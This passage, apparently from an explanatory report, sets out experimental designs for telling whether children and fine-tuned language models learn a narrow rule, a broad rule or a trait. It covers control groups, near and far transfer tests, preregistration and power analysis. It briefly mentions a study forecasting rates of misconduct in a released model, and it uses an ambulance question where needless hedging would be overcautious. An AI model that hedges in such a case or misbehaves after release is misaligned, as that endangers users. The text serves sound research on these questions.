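| Holds back when the act would do harm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Confidence after the fourth** | **93%** | **1%** | **6%** |

When the broad rule is included as a possible explanation, the same three results give only 62% confidence in a trait. The fourth test raises this to 93%, because it is the only one of the four where the expected results for a broad rule and a trait are very different.

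### One design for children and models

A single experiment can include these controls. In three taught groups, children lend pencils equally often over two weeks, and an adult thanks them equally warmly. The first group also hears a reason, such as "now he can finish his drawing". The second hears a label, "you're someone who helps". The third hears a neutral remark of similar length, such as "it's nearly lunchtime". A fourth group gets no teaching.

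To test models, researchers fine-tune four copies of one model on the same health questions. Three copies train on answers that admit uncertainty where the evidence is weak. The first copy's answers also explain that admitting uncertainty lets users decide how far to rely on an answer, the second's describe the assistant as honest, and the third's contain neutral text of the same length. The fourth copy trains on ordinary answers.

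| | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Taught act | Lending a pencil to the boy at the table | Admitting uncertainty about health |
| Near test | Lending him a ruler | Admitting uncertainty about tax |
| Middle test | Helping a girl from another class carry books | Flagging an unchecked figure while working as an agent |
| Far test | Comforting a crying child | Admitting a mistake in finished work |
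| The usual act defeats its purpose | The boy wants the pencil to jab someone | A user asks whether to call an ambulance for someone who isn't breathing |
| No sign of a test | The child chooses in private | The question comes from a real conversation |
| Delayed test | A month later, with a new adult | After further training on unrelated material |

In the ambulance case, the answer is certain and hedging could lead to a death, so a model that cares whether users can rely on it should simply say yes. The delayed test for models involves further training because waiting alone would not change them.

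Coders should not know which group they are scoring. An early test can influence a later one, so each model test should start a new conversation, and different children should take the tests in different orders. Researchers should also test models with reasoning both on and off, and repeat the far test with the original cue present, such as the teacher nearby or a medical setting, in case the disposition appears only under certain conditions.

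Before collecting data, the researchers should write down what each pattern would mean:

- **Narrow rule:** the taught act becomes more common than in the untaught group, but the middle and far tests show no meaningful change, even with the original cue present.
- **Broad rule:** the near and middle tests improve, but the learner still hands over the pencil or hedges about the ambulance.
- **Trait:** the far test improves as well, the learner holds back when the usual act would do harm, and the change lasts in private and after the delay.
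- **Undecided:** the taught act itself did not increase, or the results are too imprecise to exclude a meaningful change.

Comparing the taught groups with each other shows whether the reason or label broadened the lesson. If all the groups learned to lend pencils equally well but only the group that heard a reason went on to comfort others, the reason broadened the lesson. If they all did equally well on every test, the reason and label made no difference, but all the groups could still have learned a trait.

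Writing down how results will be judged before seeing them matters because mixed results are easy to reinterpret. Williams and colleagues fixed three predictions before looking at data from the released model. One was that their method would forecast rates of misconduct better than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the average score they had chosen in advance, so they reported no support for that prediction. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have presented the 11 categories as a success.

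A verdict of "narrow rule" also requires evidence that any transfer is too small to matter. For each result that shows no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed, and the same approach works for children. Suppose researchers decide that a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would matter. If the true difference is zero, they need about 190 children in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference that large in either direction.
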